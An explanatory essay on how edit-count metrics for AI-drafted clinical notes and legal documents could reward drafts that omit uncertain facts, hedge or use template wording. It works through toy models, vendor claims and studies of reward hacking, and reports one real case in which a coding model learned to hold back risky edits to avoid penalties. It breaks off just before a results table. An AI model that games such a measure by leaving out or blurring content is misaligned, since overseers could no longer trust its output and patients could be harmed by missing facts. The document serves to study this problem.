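# How omission, hedging and short template text lower edit rates on AI-drafted documents

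## How AI drafts are reviewed and how edits are counted

Many doctors, nurses and lawyers now start their paperwork from an AI-written draft. They read it, change what looks wrong or incomplete, and sign, send or file the result. If the software keeps both the draft and the final version, a hospital or a vendor can count the changes, and vendors often cite a low count as proof that the drafts are good.

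A low edit count can have causes other than accuracy. Reviewers leave a sentence alone when it is right, but they may also do so because it is too vague to be wrong or because it is standard wording that would suit almost any case. If the draft omits a fact, there is no text to correct. A system that omitted more facts and used more vague or standard wording could therefore get fewer edits without being more accurate. No study appears to have found a deployed system learning to do this, and the concern rests on indirect evidence.

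### From source record to final document

Products that vendors call ambient scribes record the conversation between clinician and patient and draft a visit note from it. According to *How AI Medical Scribes Work* (2026), a guide from Commure, which sells one, speech recognition turns the audio into text, another program identifies who is speaking, and a language-processing system sorts the content into the sections of a standard clinical note. The draft appears within seconds of the recording ending.

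Clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, use a scribe made by the company Abridge. It drafts up to four sections of the note (the history of the present illness, the physical exam, the results, and the assessment and plan). The clinician chooses which sections to insert into the patient's record, edits them and signs. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 of these clinicians about what they change. Some corrected misheard drug names, or a spouse's medical history that the draft had assigned to the patient. Others added missing "pertinent negatives", which are symptoms that the patient denied and whose absence helps to rule out a diagnosis.

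*Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, an Abridge white paper by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes a tool the company gives clinicians for checking draft notes. When a clinician highlights a passage in the note, the tool brings up the matching part of the transcript. This helps with correcting a doubtful sentence but not with adding a missing symptom, because there is no passage to highlight. The clinician has to remember the symptom or reread the transcript.

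For patient messages, the source record is the patient's question and chart. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied the drafting and review process at a Dutch academic hospital in 2024. One language model categorized each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A stronger model then drafted a reply using the message, the instructions for that category and selected items from the chart, such as allergies, medications and future appointments. The clinician saw the message and the draft and chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. The software did not let anyone send the draft without reviewing it.

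The Dutch researchers show one draft beside the reply the clinician sent. The patient had had norovirus and needed to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting until then. The clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of inflammation in the gut) and explained what would happen if the result was high. Nothing in the draft was plainly false, but the clinician replaced its general advice with advice about this patient.

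Legal drafting works in the same way, but the source is a case file, which may hold contracts, witness statements and earlier filings. A lawyer gives the system the file and asks for a letter, a contract or a motion. The lawyer then checks the draft against the file and the law, edits it, and sends or files it. There is usually no single recording to compare the draft with, and the lawyer uses professional judgment to decide which facts and arguments belong in it.

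### Counting the changes

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Take a one-sentence draft and its final version:

- Draft: *Patient reports mild left knee pain for six weeks.*
- Final: *Patient reports right knee pain for about six weeks.*

The reviewer deleted "mild", replaced "left" with "right" and inserted "about". The same changes can't be made with fewer single-word edits, so the edit distance, counted in words, is 3. Correcting the wrong knee adds 1 to the distance, the same as inserting "about".

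There are several ways to count edits. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) describes the classic measure, Levenshtein distance, which counts changes to single characters and would give a larger number here. Translation edit rate, from machine translation research, counts changes to words and treats moving a block of text as one edit.

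An edit rate is the edit distance divided by a document length. Both versions of the knee sentence have nine words, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%, whichever version's length is used. Usually the two lengths differ, and the choice changes the rate. Speech researchers calculate "word error rate" in nearly the same way. In an example from Oberst and colleagues, a transcript omits three of 24 words and gets one wrong, for a rate of 4/24, or 0.167. All three missing words count as errors because the transcript is compared with one written by a human listener. When a draft is compared with the final document instead, a missing word counts only if the reviewer added it.

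The percentage of words retained is the share of the draft's words that remain in the final document. In the knee example, seven of nine words remain, or 78%. Adding words does not lower the percentage. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used a related measure, ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap of single words between draft and reply. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so "Patient reports pain and denies swelling" and "Patient denies pain and reports swelling" overlap completely, even though they report opposite findings.

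The unedited share is the proportion of drafts that professionals sign or send without any change. It depends on which drafts are counted. Clinicians in the Dutch hospital can start from a blank page, so a share computed only over replies that began from the draft would leave out every draft they rejected outright. A "minimally edited" share is a looser measure because it counts drafts whose changes fall below a threshold, and whoever reports it chooses the threshold and the kinds of change that count.

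Devatine and Abraham propose a measure meant to track the reviewer's work more closely. It borrows from file compression. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm cuts a text into phrases, each the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier in the text, so a repetitive text needs few phrases. Write LZ(S) for the number of phrases in the draft S, and LZ(S | T) for the number when the final text T follows the draft. The distance is

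d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S),

which is roughly the number of new pieces needed to build the final text once the draft is available. A paragraph that the reviewer moved costs little, because it already exists in the draft.

In a test of the compression distance, a language model answered 200 French accounting questions without access to the expert answers. Four accountants then each corrected all 200 answers, with the expert text at hand, while being timed. The compression distance had a correlation of 0.71 with editing time, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance and 0.42 for translation edit rate. When the calculation also allowed for text that the accountants could have copied from the expert answers, the correlation rose to 0.81 for the compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein. On a set of translations, where the editing tool did not directly support moving blocks of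 text, the two distances did about equally well. The compression distance is therefore a better measure of effort, at least where people move and paste text. It is no better at finding errors that nobody fixed, because when the final text is identical to the draft, the second copy adds at most a phrase or two and the distance is at its minimum.

Edit distance and message length are common measures in research too, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies.

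### Few edits as a selling point

The company DeepScribe has built an edit measure into its headline quality score. Oleson (2024), in *DeepScore*, takes the plain average of six percentages:

| Component | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Content free of major defects | 95.9% | audit of 100 test notes |
| Content free of critical defects | 100.0% | same audit |
| Relevant content captured | 90.2% | same audit |
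| Captured content accurate | 96.2% | same audit |
| Minimally edited notes | 95.0% | 135,900 notes in use, January to June 2024 |
| Medical terms transcribed correctly | 95.3% | 10 test notes |
| DeepScore | 95.4% | average of the six |

A note counts as minimally edited if the clinician substituted fewer than 10% of its words, regardless of how many they added or deleted. According to Oleson, additions and deletions are less reliable signs of error because clinicians add things that nobody said during the visit and delete relevant things for reasons of their own. That is a fair point, but excluding additions means a clinician could add three symptoms the draft had omitted and the note would still count as minimally edited. Because the average is unweighted, a point gained for minimal editing cancels a point lost on captured content.

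The audit is the more informative part. Its auditors compared each test note with one that an expert human scribe had written from the same transcript, and by Oleson's definition the 90.2% means that nearly a tenth of the key content was missing, at a severity the auditors rated major or critical. (This is hard to square with the 95.9% in the top row. Over the same set of content, both figures cannot be right.)

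Nabla, another scribe company, wrote in *Evaluating Medical Note Generation* (2023) that clinicians edit "only 5% of the notes", and cited this as evidence of its models' precision. By June 2024 its browser-extension listing repeated the figure under the words "Outstanding accuracy". The 2023 post also tested completeness. Nabla's engineers and doctors listed 1,088 facts that should or could appear in the notes of 86 visits, and GPT-4 checked for them in notes generated with four underlying models. The weakest model's notes contained 46% of the facts and the best model's contained 78%, so even the best model left out, on average, nearly three of about thirteen facts per visit.

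Nabla cautions that some of the facts were optional, such as whether a patient plays golf, and the 5% came from a different and much larger set of notes. The two numbers therefore do not prove that clinicians were signing incomplete notes, but they make it hard to read the 5% as a sign that little was missing.

DeepScribe's *What Clinicians Want Next From Ambient AI* repeats the 95% figure in response to a 2025 KLAS Research survey report. In that report, clinicians complained about output that needs editing, and specialists also complained that the tools oversimplify or skip needed information. A low substitution rate addresses only the complaint about editing. By May 2026, DeepScribe's product page, *AI Clinical Documentation Software*, advertised a "99.92% note approval rating" without defining approval.

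*AI tools help doctors spend more time with patients*, from WashU IT at Washington University in St. Louis, repeats a figure from Abridge of 85% "content retention". It also estimates that clinicians save 85% of their drafting time, but doesn't explain how the first figure leads to the second. In early 2026 Epic, which makes health-record software used by many hospitals, reported that staff at one medical group accepted 92% of AI-written prior-authorization responses without edits. These responses are formal answers to insurers, who must approve a drug before they will pay for it, and are probably the documents in these claims most like a legal filing.

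Some vendors warn about missing content. Suki's *The broken ruler* (2026) cautions that polished AI notes can "quietly leave out something the patient said". Suki's researchers still count physician acceptance among the factors that matter most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*. In its guide for buyers, Commure says that omissions are the most common error and advises reviewing for completeness above all. It also says that if routine notes still need significant editing after the first week, the system is capturing poorly or the template is wrong. But a clinician who took the advice about omissions seriously might well edit a good deal.

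### Omission, hedging and template text

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her right knee has hurt for six weeks, hurts most going down stairs, and gave way twice last week. A faithful note would read: "Right knee pain for six weeks, worst going down stairs; gave way twice last week."

An omission is content that belongs in the document but is missing from the draft, such as "Right knee pain for six weeks, worst going down stairs." If it is still missing when the doctor signs, it is a retained omission. A document's completeness, which technical papers call recall, is the share of the content it should contain that it does contain.

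Hedging is wording that commits the writer to less, as in "Right knee pain for some weeks, with possible instability at times." This hedge is evasive because the patient gave a duration and a count. Other hedges are justified. Some clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they write "low suspicion for lupus" when "not lupus" would claim too much. Others said the scribe had turned their "possibly" into a settled diagnosis. Whether a hedge is evasive depends on the evidence, so counting cautious words cannot show which hedges are evasive.

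Template text is standard wording that would fit many cases and gives little information about the one being documented. An example is "Knee symptoms reviewed and management options discussed with patient", which may be entirely true. Clinicians at Irvine described a similar problem when they complained that drafts reduced a detailed conversation about side effects and consent to a mention of "risks".

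All three rewritings matter more because edit counts are used not only in advertising but also to help decide which models clinicians get. According to Abridge's *Innovation at the Speed of Trust* (2026), the company tests new models on live users and tracks star ratings and how much clinicians edit, rewrite or restructure the notes. A model that consistently beats the existing one on these measures goes into general release. It must first pass automated scoring, review by the company's clinicians and an outside audit, so a low edit count alone would not get a bad model released.

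Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If a company favors models whose drafts clinicians edit less, it favors anything that reduces editing, not only accuracy.

In the knee example, the draft reads "Right knee pain for six weeks, worst going down stairs". Every word is correct, but the draft omits that the knee gave way. If the doctor remembers this and types "gave way twice last week", the note is complete and the edit distance is five words, half the length of the draft. If the doctor signs the draft unchanged, the edit distance is zero and the record is missing a symptom that can point to a torn ligament.

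## Why an edit count misses what a draft leaves out

Whether omission generally lowers edit counts depends on how often reviewers notice gaps and how much they would have changed the missing material had it been included. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the comparison exact.

### Stating an uncertain item or omitting it

Suppose part of a visit recording is hard to make out, and the drafting system's best guess is this 20-word sentence about a blood pressure drug:

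*She stopped taking lisinopril in March because of a dry cough, and her home blood pressure readings have since risen.*

The draft can state the item or omit it. Five quantities determine which choice leads to fewer edits:

- p is the probability that the sentence is wrong.
- d is the probability that the reviewer catches the error if it is wrong.
- f is the number of words the reviewer changes to fix it.
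- r is the probability that the reviewer notices the gap if the draft omits the item.
- k is the number of words the reviewer then inserts.

Stating the item costs p × d × f edited words on average, and omitting it costs r × k. Omission therefore lowers the expected count only when

r × k < p × d × f.

Let p = 0.4, d = 0.8, f = 10 and k = 20. Stating the item costs 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2 words. Omitting it costs 20 × r words, which is less than 3.2 only if r is below 0.16, or roughly one gap in six. Over 100 such items, the results are:

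| | State all 100 | Omit all, r = 0.10 | Omit all, r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words edited | 320 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Items correct in the final document | 92 | 10 | 50 |
| Items false in the final document | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Items missing (retained omissions) | 0 | 90 | 50 |

At r = 0.10, a company comparing two systems by edit count would prefer the one that omits these items, and would end up with 90 omissions in its final documents instead of 8 false statements. That is better only if a false statement does more than eleven times as much harm as an omission, which could be true of a drug dose but is unlikely for most items.

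At r = 0.50 the result reverses. Omission now leads to 10 edited words per item, three times as many as stating the item would, so a company that selects for few edits would favor complete drafts. Half of the omitted items still never reach the final document.

The value of r surely varies with what is missing, and researchers can measure it by planting gaps in drafts. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, gives examples of real omissions. In one visit the clinician told the patient that the working diagnosis was gastroenteritis, but the note contained no diagnosis, which a clinician would probably notice. In another, the plan left out the clinician's advice to stay off work, which mattered because the patient was a nurse. That gap is easier to miss because the rest of the plan still reads as complete. A third note did not mention allergies, although the clinician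 had asked about them and was prescribing a drug.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of whether language models can detect missing facts in clinical notes, distinguishes complete omissions, where the fact appears nowhere in the note, from partial ones, where the main statement is gone but the fact still appears elsewhere. A leftover mention may prompt the reviewer to look for the rest. If so, selecting for few edits would favor complete omissions over partial ones.

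### Which items are worth omitting

Omission reduces edits mainly when the system is unsure about an item. With the other numbers unchanged, omitting an item that is 95% likely to be right reduces edits only if reviewers notice fewer than 2% of such gaps.

The same inequality gives a confidence threshold. At r = 0.10, stating an item leads to fewer edits than omitting it only when p is below 0.25, so a system chosen for few edits would state only items with confidence above 75%. At r = 0.05, the threshold rises to 87.5%. At r = 0.50, stating the item always leads to fewer edits, even if it is almost certainly wrong.

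That last case resembles an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists well-known benchmarks that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. It proposes that the instructions state a confidence threshold below which a model should not guess. Edit counting also sets a threshold, but nobody chooses it, and it depends on how well reviewers notice gaps.

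Real edits provide a rough check on the values of f and k. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 AI-drafted note sections with the text that clinicians at University of California Health finalized. Its totals work out to about 6.5 new words for each sentence that clinicians reworded and 15 for each sentence they added. The ratio of f to k is then about 0.43, close to the 0.5 assumed above, and the threshold drops from 0.16 to 0.14. The check is rough because the method counts a heavily rewritten sentence as one deletion and one addition.

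Clinicians also make many additions that do not repair omissions. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analyzed a vendor's records of 30,000 visits and estimated that more than 45% of edited notes contained information that the clinician had added and the model's inputs did not support. For instance, a clinician may add something she observed but never said aloud. No draft could have included it, so adding it raises the edit count of complete and incomplete drafts alike.

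The model leaves out edits to text that was already correct. Jeong and colleagues list "condensation" and changes of format and style among the edits clinicians make. In the California data, clinicians dropped 216,199 draft sentences and added 165,939, and Zhou and colleagues suggest redundancy and personal style among the possible reasons for the deletions. Such edits can only be made to sentences that are in the draft. If reviewers reword one correct item in five and change five words each time, stating an item adds another 0.6 edited words on average, and the threshold rises from 0.16 to 0.19.

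Another assumption in the model is that every wrong statement has a correct version that belongs in the document, but some wrong statements should simply be left out. *One note in three* describes a note that recorded counseling about the risks of aspirin, when the transcript showed that the clinician had only asked whether someone else had discussed them. Leaving the sentence out would have been correct. If every wrong statement were of this kind, only the 60 true items in 100 could go missing. Omission would then lead to 0.6 × 20 × r edited words per item, the threshold would rise to about 0.27, and at r = 0.10 there would be 54 retained omissions instead of 90. Selection for few edits would favor omission more strongly, but some of the omitted statements would be wrong ones that should be left out.

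Reviewers who hurry will catch fewer errors and notice fewer gaps. If d and r both halve, the number of edits halves whether or not the system omits material, so hurrying doesn't change which way of drafting gets fewer edits.

### Hedged and template wording

A draft can also keep the item and make it vaguer:

*She has had some difficulty with blood pressure medication in the past, and home readings may have changed somewhat since.*

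The vague sentence is true whether the patient stopped in March or in May, and whether the reason was a cough or a rash. A reviewer will change it only if she finds it too vague and remembers, or looks up, what the patient said. Suppose that happens 15% of the time and she changes eight words. The expected edit is then 0.15 × 8 = 1.2 words, compared with 3.2 for stating the item and 2.0 for omitting it at r = 0.10. Over 100 items there would be no false statements and no complete omissions, but 85 final documents would contain a vague sentence when replaying the recording might have supplied the details.

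If the patient herself was vague, however, the hedge is justified and the firm sentence is the error, so the draft with fewer edits is also the better one. An edit count does not distinguish a justified hedge from an unjustified one.

Clinicians often want more hedging than scribes provide. Zhou and colleagues counted 10,381 hedging terms added and 6,990 removed in the text that clinicians reworded. Among sections where the hedging changed, 3,440 became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common single swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Some clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed expected drafts hedged by default to need fewer corrections, as the model also predicts.

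These counts call for some caution because the list of 536 hedging terms includes "or" and "if". The second most frequent swap was "or" to "if", which often has little to do with doubt. The comparison also covers only passages that clinicians reworded, so it can't show how often they left a vague sentence unchanged, which is the number needed for the model. The 6,990 removals do show that hedging can lead to edits too. A system that hedged everything would still prompt edits from clinicians who want a plain statement.

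Template text goes further and drops the content altogether:

*Reviewed medications and home blood pressure readings with the patient today, answered all questions, and discussed the plan going forward.*

Template text leaves out the facts about lisinopril, just as a draft that skipped the subject would. It therefore adds about as much to a plain edit count, on average, as an omission does. It might add less if mentioning medications makes the reviewer less likely to notice what is missing.

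### How the divisor changes the incentive

Most published figures are rates, and a rate can fall because its divisor grows. If a reviewer edited 30 words in a document with a final length of 300, the edit rate, measured against final length, is 10%. If the draft had contained another 150 words of template text that the reviewer accepted, the rate would be 30/450, or 6.7%, even though the reviewer would have made the same edits and had 50% more text to read.

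Cutting text has a less predictable effect. If the document shrinks to 200 words and the reviewer still edits 30, the rate rises to 15%. If the cut removes half the edits, the rate is 15/200, or 7.5%. Cutting a third of the document lowers the rate only if it removes more than a third of the edits. Brevity therefore lowers the edit count but, unlike padding, may not lower the rate. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) point out in *AI Scribes* that scribes may leave out clinically significant details to keep notes concise.

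Final length is a divisor that at least one vendor uses. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which the scribe's vendor calculated the percentage of each note retained as

1 − (words added, substituted or deleted) / (words in the final note).

This formula divides by the final length, so text added to fill a gap also enlarges the divisor. If a reviewer adds 40 words to a 200-word draft, the edit rate is 40/240, or 17%. Dividing by the draft's length would give 20%. Deletions shrink the divisor, so cutting a 300-word draft to 100 words gives an edit rate of 200% by final length and 67% by draft length. Padding therefore lowers the edit rate only if reviewers leave it in. The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts directly and reported omissions in 18% of them, which the percentage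 of text retained could not have shown.

With a rate, the best way to handle the lisinopril item changes too. Suppose the rest of the final document has 300 words, 30 of them edited, and r is again 0.10. The averages are:

| The draft's treatment of the item | Words edited | Final length | Edit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States it | 33.2 | 320 | 10.4% |
| Omits it | 32.0 | 302 | 10.6% |
| Puts template text in its place | 32.0 | 322 | 9.9% |
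| Hedges it | 31.2 | 320 | 9.8% |

Leaving an item out produces a lower edit count than stating it, but a slightly higher edit rate, because the document is also shorter. Putting template text in its place removes that disadvantage. A company that selected for a low edit rate, measured against final length, would therefore have little reason to prefer short, incomplete drafts, but some reason to prefer drafts that put standard or vague wording where the uncertain facts should be.

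The unedited share is more sensitive to omission than either of these measures, because a one-word edit makes a document count as edited just as a 20-word insertion does. The values of f and k therefore don't affect the share, and omission raises it whenever r is below p × d, which is 0.32 in the example. Suppose a document has five such items, the reviewer makes no other edits, and the items are independent. If the draft states all five, the chance that the document goes out unedited is 0.68⁵, or 15%. If it omits all five and r is 0.10, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

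Some measures, including DeepScribe's "minimally edited" share and the percentage of the draft's words retained, do not count insertions. This sets k to zero in the model, so omitting an uncertain item scores better than stating it, even if reviewers notice every gap.

### Rewarding only the measured tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

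Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. For given costs and risks, the best rate of bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

C₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the teacher puts more effort into the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. The bonus should be smaller, perhaps zero, if the tasks compete for the teacher's time (C₁₂ is positive), and larger if work on one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

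Selecting AI drafting systems for few edits does some good while a company can still make improvements such as better speech recognition, which makes notes more accurate and more complete. But if reviewers notice few gaps, it also favors leaving out passages that remain unclear, which makes notes less complete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, about a builder whose client can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether it is done carefully. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would make the builder attend only to speed. The proof assumes that the client cannot measure care at all, that the builder finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, and that the builder is willing to do some work for a fixed wage.

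Edit counts only partly fit these assumptions. They partly measure completeness, because reviewers fill the gaps they notice, and the result weakens as r rises. A drafting system also has no wage or working day to divide. Its closest equivalent to work done for a fixed wage is whatever completeness it gets from training and instructions unrelated to edits. The theory therefore supports giving edit counts less weight where gaps are hard to notice, but it does not show that companies should ignore the counts.

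Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory to AI systems. They model a system as dividing limited effort among several qualities, each with a true weight w. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behavior. A quality the evaluation misses keeps a weight of only (1 − λ) × w, while a quality it covers gets additional weight from the evaluation. Wang and Huang prove that the system then puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation misses.

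An edit count covers completeness only weakly, and the proof extends to such partial coverage. The quality that loses the largest share of its true weight gets too little effort, and that could well be completeness if reviewers notice few gaps. The proof assumes that effort spent on one quality does not affect the others, and better speech recognition is an obvious exception. Wang and Huang accept that such overlaps reduce the distortion. They also say that the result fails if the evaluation covers every quality or if the system does not respond to the evaluation.

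### Objectives that leave out some of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the outcome could get. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a shared constraint prevents them all from continuing to rise together. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

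Their first theorem is that if the machine optimizes its objective until it settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its floor. If such an attribute were still above its floor, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not yet have settled.

Edit counts depend on completeness as long as reviewers notice what is missing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply literally to drafting with completeness as the missing attribute. It would predict an empty document, which a reviewer would notice at once and have to type in full. Its reasoning does apply to the gaps reviewers don't notice. A system under strong selection for few edits could keep dropping uncertain items until the next omission would add more edits than it saved.

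The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. One condition is that a missing attribute can fall low enough. Completeness can't fall below zero, so unlimited loss does not follow from an incomplete note or contract, though either can be dangerous.

Both theorems also assume that the machine optimizes its objective as far as possible. A company that chooses among a few candidate models and audits them before release optimizes far less, and moderate optimization can be useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a recommendation system whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first and falls only later. Similarly, the first drop in a scribe's edit rate may reflect real improvement even if a later drop does not.

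The paper offers two remedies. The machine can hold the missing attributes constant while it optimizes the rest. For drafting, that would mean treating a lower edit count as progress only if the drafts were no less complete. Or the person can regularly revise the objective to include whatever currently matters most. In the model, she can do this because she sees the whole state of the world each time.

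A company that compares drafts with signed documents cannot see omissions that were never corrected, because the missing items appear in neither version. At r = 0.10, the comparison would reveal 10 of every 100 omitted items. To find the other 90, someone would have to check the recording, the chart or the case file.

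## What happens when drafting systems are trained on edits

A company that stores drafts alongside the signed documents can count the edits and use them to train the next model. Whether that model would omit more depends on how the training uses the edits.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to train a model on an edit. Imitation makes the model more likely to write the final text from the same source record. Preference learning pairs the draft with the final text and makes the final text more likely relative to the draft. Cost minimization treats the edit distance as a penalty and steers the model toward drafts with a low expected penalty.

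Suppose a draft omits that the patient stopped taking lisinopril, and the doctor signs it without noticing. Imitation trains the model to write more notes like this one, but a complete signed note would be an equally good target, so imitation copies reviewers' oversights without favoring them. Preference learning gets nothing from the note because the draft and the final text are identical. Only cost minimization counts the unnoticed omission as a success, because the note has an edit distance of zero, the best possible score.

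Training a model to imitate the final documents can even repair omissions, though slowly. If every draft omits a fact and reviewers add it one time in ten, a model that imitated the final documents perfectly would include it in 10% of its drafts. Reviewers would then add it to a tenth of the remaining 90%, so the next model would include it in 19%. The seventh model would include it in just over half.

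That calculation assumes reviewers never delete the fact. In the University of California records, clinicians deleted more sentences from drafts than they added. If some of the deleted sentences were true and belonged in the note, imitation and preference learning would both teach a model to leave out similar sentences.

### Keeping the version that people edit least

A team can get much the same effect as training a model to minimize edits by trying several prompts or model versions on real users and keeping the one with the lowest edit rate. This method can only select habits that at least one of the candidates already has. Abridge's live tests are a mild form of this selection, because the amount of editing is only one of several things the company checks.

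The nearest evidence from products in use comes from programming tools. GitHub originally tuned Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realized that focusing heavily on acceptance could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub describes this as a risk and doesn't say to what extent it happened. For its newer model, it reports a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters", a measure to which very short suggestions add little.

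Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, on feedback from real use. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* reports a behavior close to omission, in which the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Composer's rate of editing fell steeply while this went unchecked. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

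A deployed system has therefore learned to hold back risky output when the reward favored doing so. The comparison with clinical notes is loose, because the reward concerned the model's own edits, not a reviewer's corrections. A programmer who gets a question instead of code can also see at once that the code is missing, while a doctor reading a fluent note with one symptom left out has no such cue. Nor would the company have a drop in the model's own edits to alert it, and it would probably welcome a drop in doctors' corrections.

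### Learning a user's preferences: PRELUDE and CIPHER

Edits can also change the instructions a model receives while the model itself stays the same. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, proposed a framework for this called PRELUDE. It assumes that a hidden preference, which someone could describe in a few words, explains a user's edits. The system tries to infer that preference so as to minimize total edit distance over time. CIPHER, the method they built on this framework, works as follows:

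1. A new document arrives, and CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents (either one or five in the experiments).
2. It looks up the preference description stored with each, such as "bullet points, brief". If there are several, a language model combines them into one.
3. The language model writes a draft, with the combined preference in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft, and CIPHER measures the edit distance.
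5. If the distance is no greater than a set threshold, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used as the right one for this document. If the distance is greater, the language model infers a new preference that would explain the edits, and CIPHER stores that one.

Without the threshold, the language model would have to explain nearly untouched drafts, and it would infer that the user had no preferences when the draft had already met them. But the threshold also means that after a small edit, CIPHER stores the same preference it used to write the draft. If that preference is "brief" and the user doesn't notice that the draft leaves out an important fact, CIPHER stores "brief" again and will apply it to similar documents in future.

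Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 rounds of each. GPT-4 simulated the user. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and by 73% for emails. The email total fell from 31,103 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 8,391, compared with 1,851 for a system told the true preferences. The share of drafts the simulated user left unchanged rose only a little, so most of the gain came from smaller edits.

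The test could not have detected missing facts, because GPT-4 left a draft unedited if it satisfied a fixed list of style preferences. The list for summaries of Wikipedia pages was bullet points, parallel structure and brevity, so a short bulleted summary that left out the page's main point would have passed. Four of the nine lists included an explicit preference for brief, short or concise text, so some of the drop in editing may have come from drafts that contained less information.

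Gao and colleagues also had three people edit summaries to fit a stated preference, leaving unchanged any that already did. Seven others compared pairs of summaries for overall quality and preferred CIPHER's to those of the best competing method in 11 of 15 cases. Neither group was asked to look for missing facts.

### Training for the lowest edit cost

Misra and colleagues use the same two tasks but train the model itself. Their objective is to minimize

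J(π) = E[ c(x, y) + β × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ].

Here x is the source record, y is a draft, and π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model writes that draft. π₀ is the original model, and c(x, y) is the average edit distance if users receive draft y. The logarithm penalizes the model for moving away from the original, and β sets the size of that penalty. The model that minimizes J is

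π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(−c(x, y) / β).

The less people edit a draft, the more likely this ideal model is to write it. Accuracy and completeness affect that likelihood only by changing c.

In the earlier lisinopril example, stating the uncertain item led to 3.2 edited words on average, and omitting it led to 2.0 when reviewers noticed one gap in ten. If β is one word and the original model was equally likely to state or omit the item, the ideal model would omit it exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3 times as often as it stated it, or in about 77% of drafts.

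Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how users edit, which they call the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

The left side compares how often users turn draft y into y′ with how often they turn y′ into y. If they make the first change ten times as often as the second, y′ must be ten times as likely as y under the ideal model. The assumption lets Misra and colleagues prove that pairs of drafts and final texts behave like ordinary preference data, in which the text with the lower edit cost tends to be preferred.

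Unnoticed omissions cast doubt on this assumption. In the lisinopril example, the system's guess is right 60% of the time and reviewers fill one gap in ten, so they turn a draft without the sentence into one with it in 6% of cases. They hardly ever do the reverse, because when they catch an error in the sentence, they correct it instead of deleting it. Since the edits mostly add the sentence, the balance equation implies that the ideal model should state the item far more often than it omits it. This contradicts the edit costs, which imply that the model should omit the item 3.3 times as often as it states it, because drafts without it need less editing.

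This matters for the choice of training method. Preference learning follows the direction of edits, so in this example it would push the model toward including the item, while cost minimization follows the amount of editing and would push the model toward omitting it. The proof that cost-based reinforcement learning works does not use the balance equation, so it would hold even if reviewers missed most gaps, but it would then guarantee only a good score on J.

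Misra and colleagues analyzed the cost-based method but did not run it because, they said, it was difficult to implement. The version they analyzed uses a cautious estimate of edit cost that is impractical to compute in general. Their experiments therefore do not test the kind of training most likely to reward omission directly.

They did test imitation and preference learning, separately and combined. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user. A "strong" user edited the training drafts to satisfy every preference on the list, while a "weak" user picked some of the preferences each time and ignored the rest. All testing used the strong user. The scores below are edit distance divided by draft length, so lower is better:

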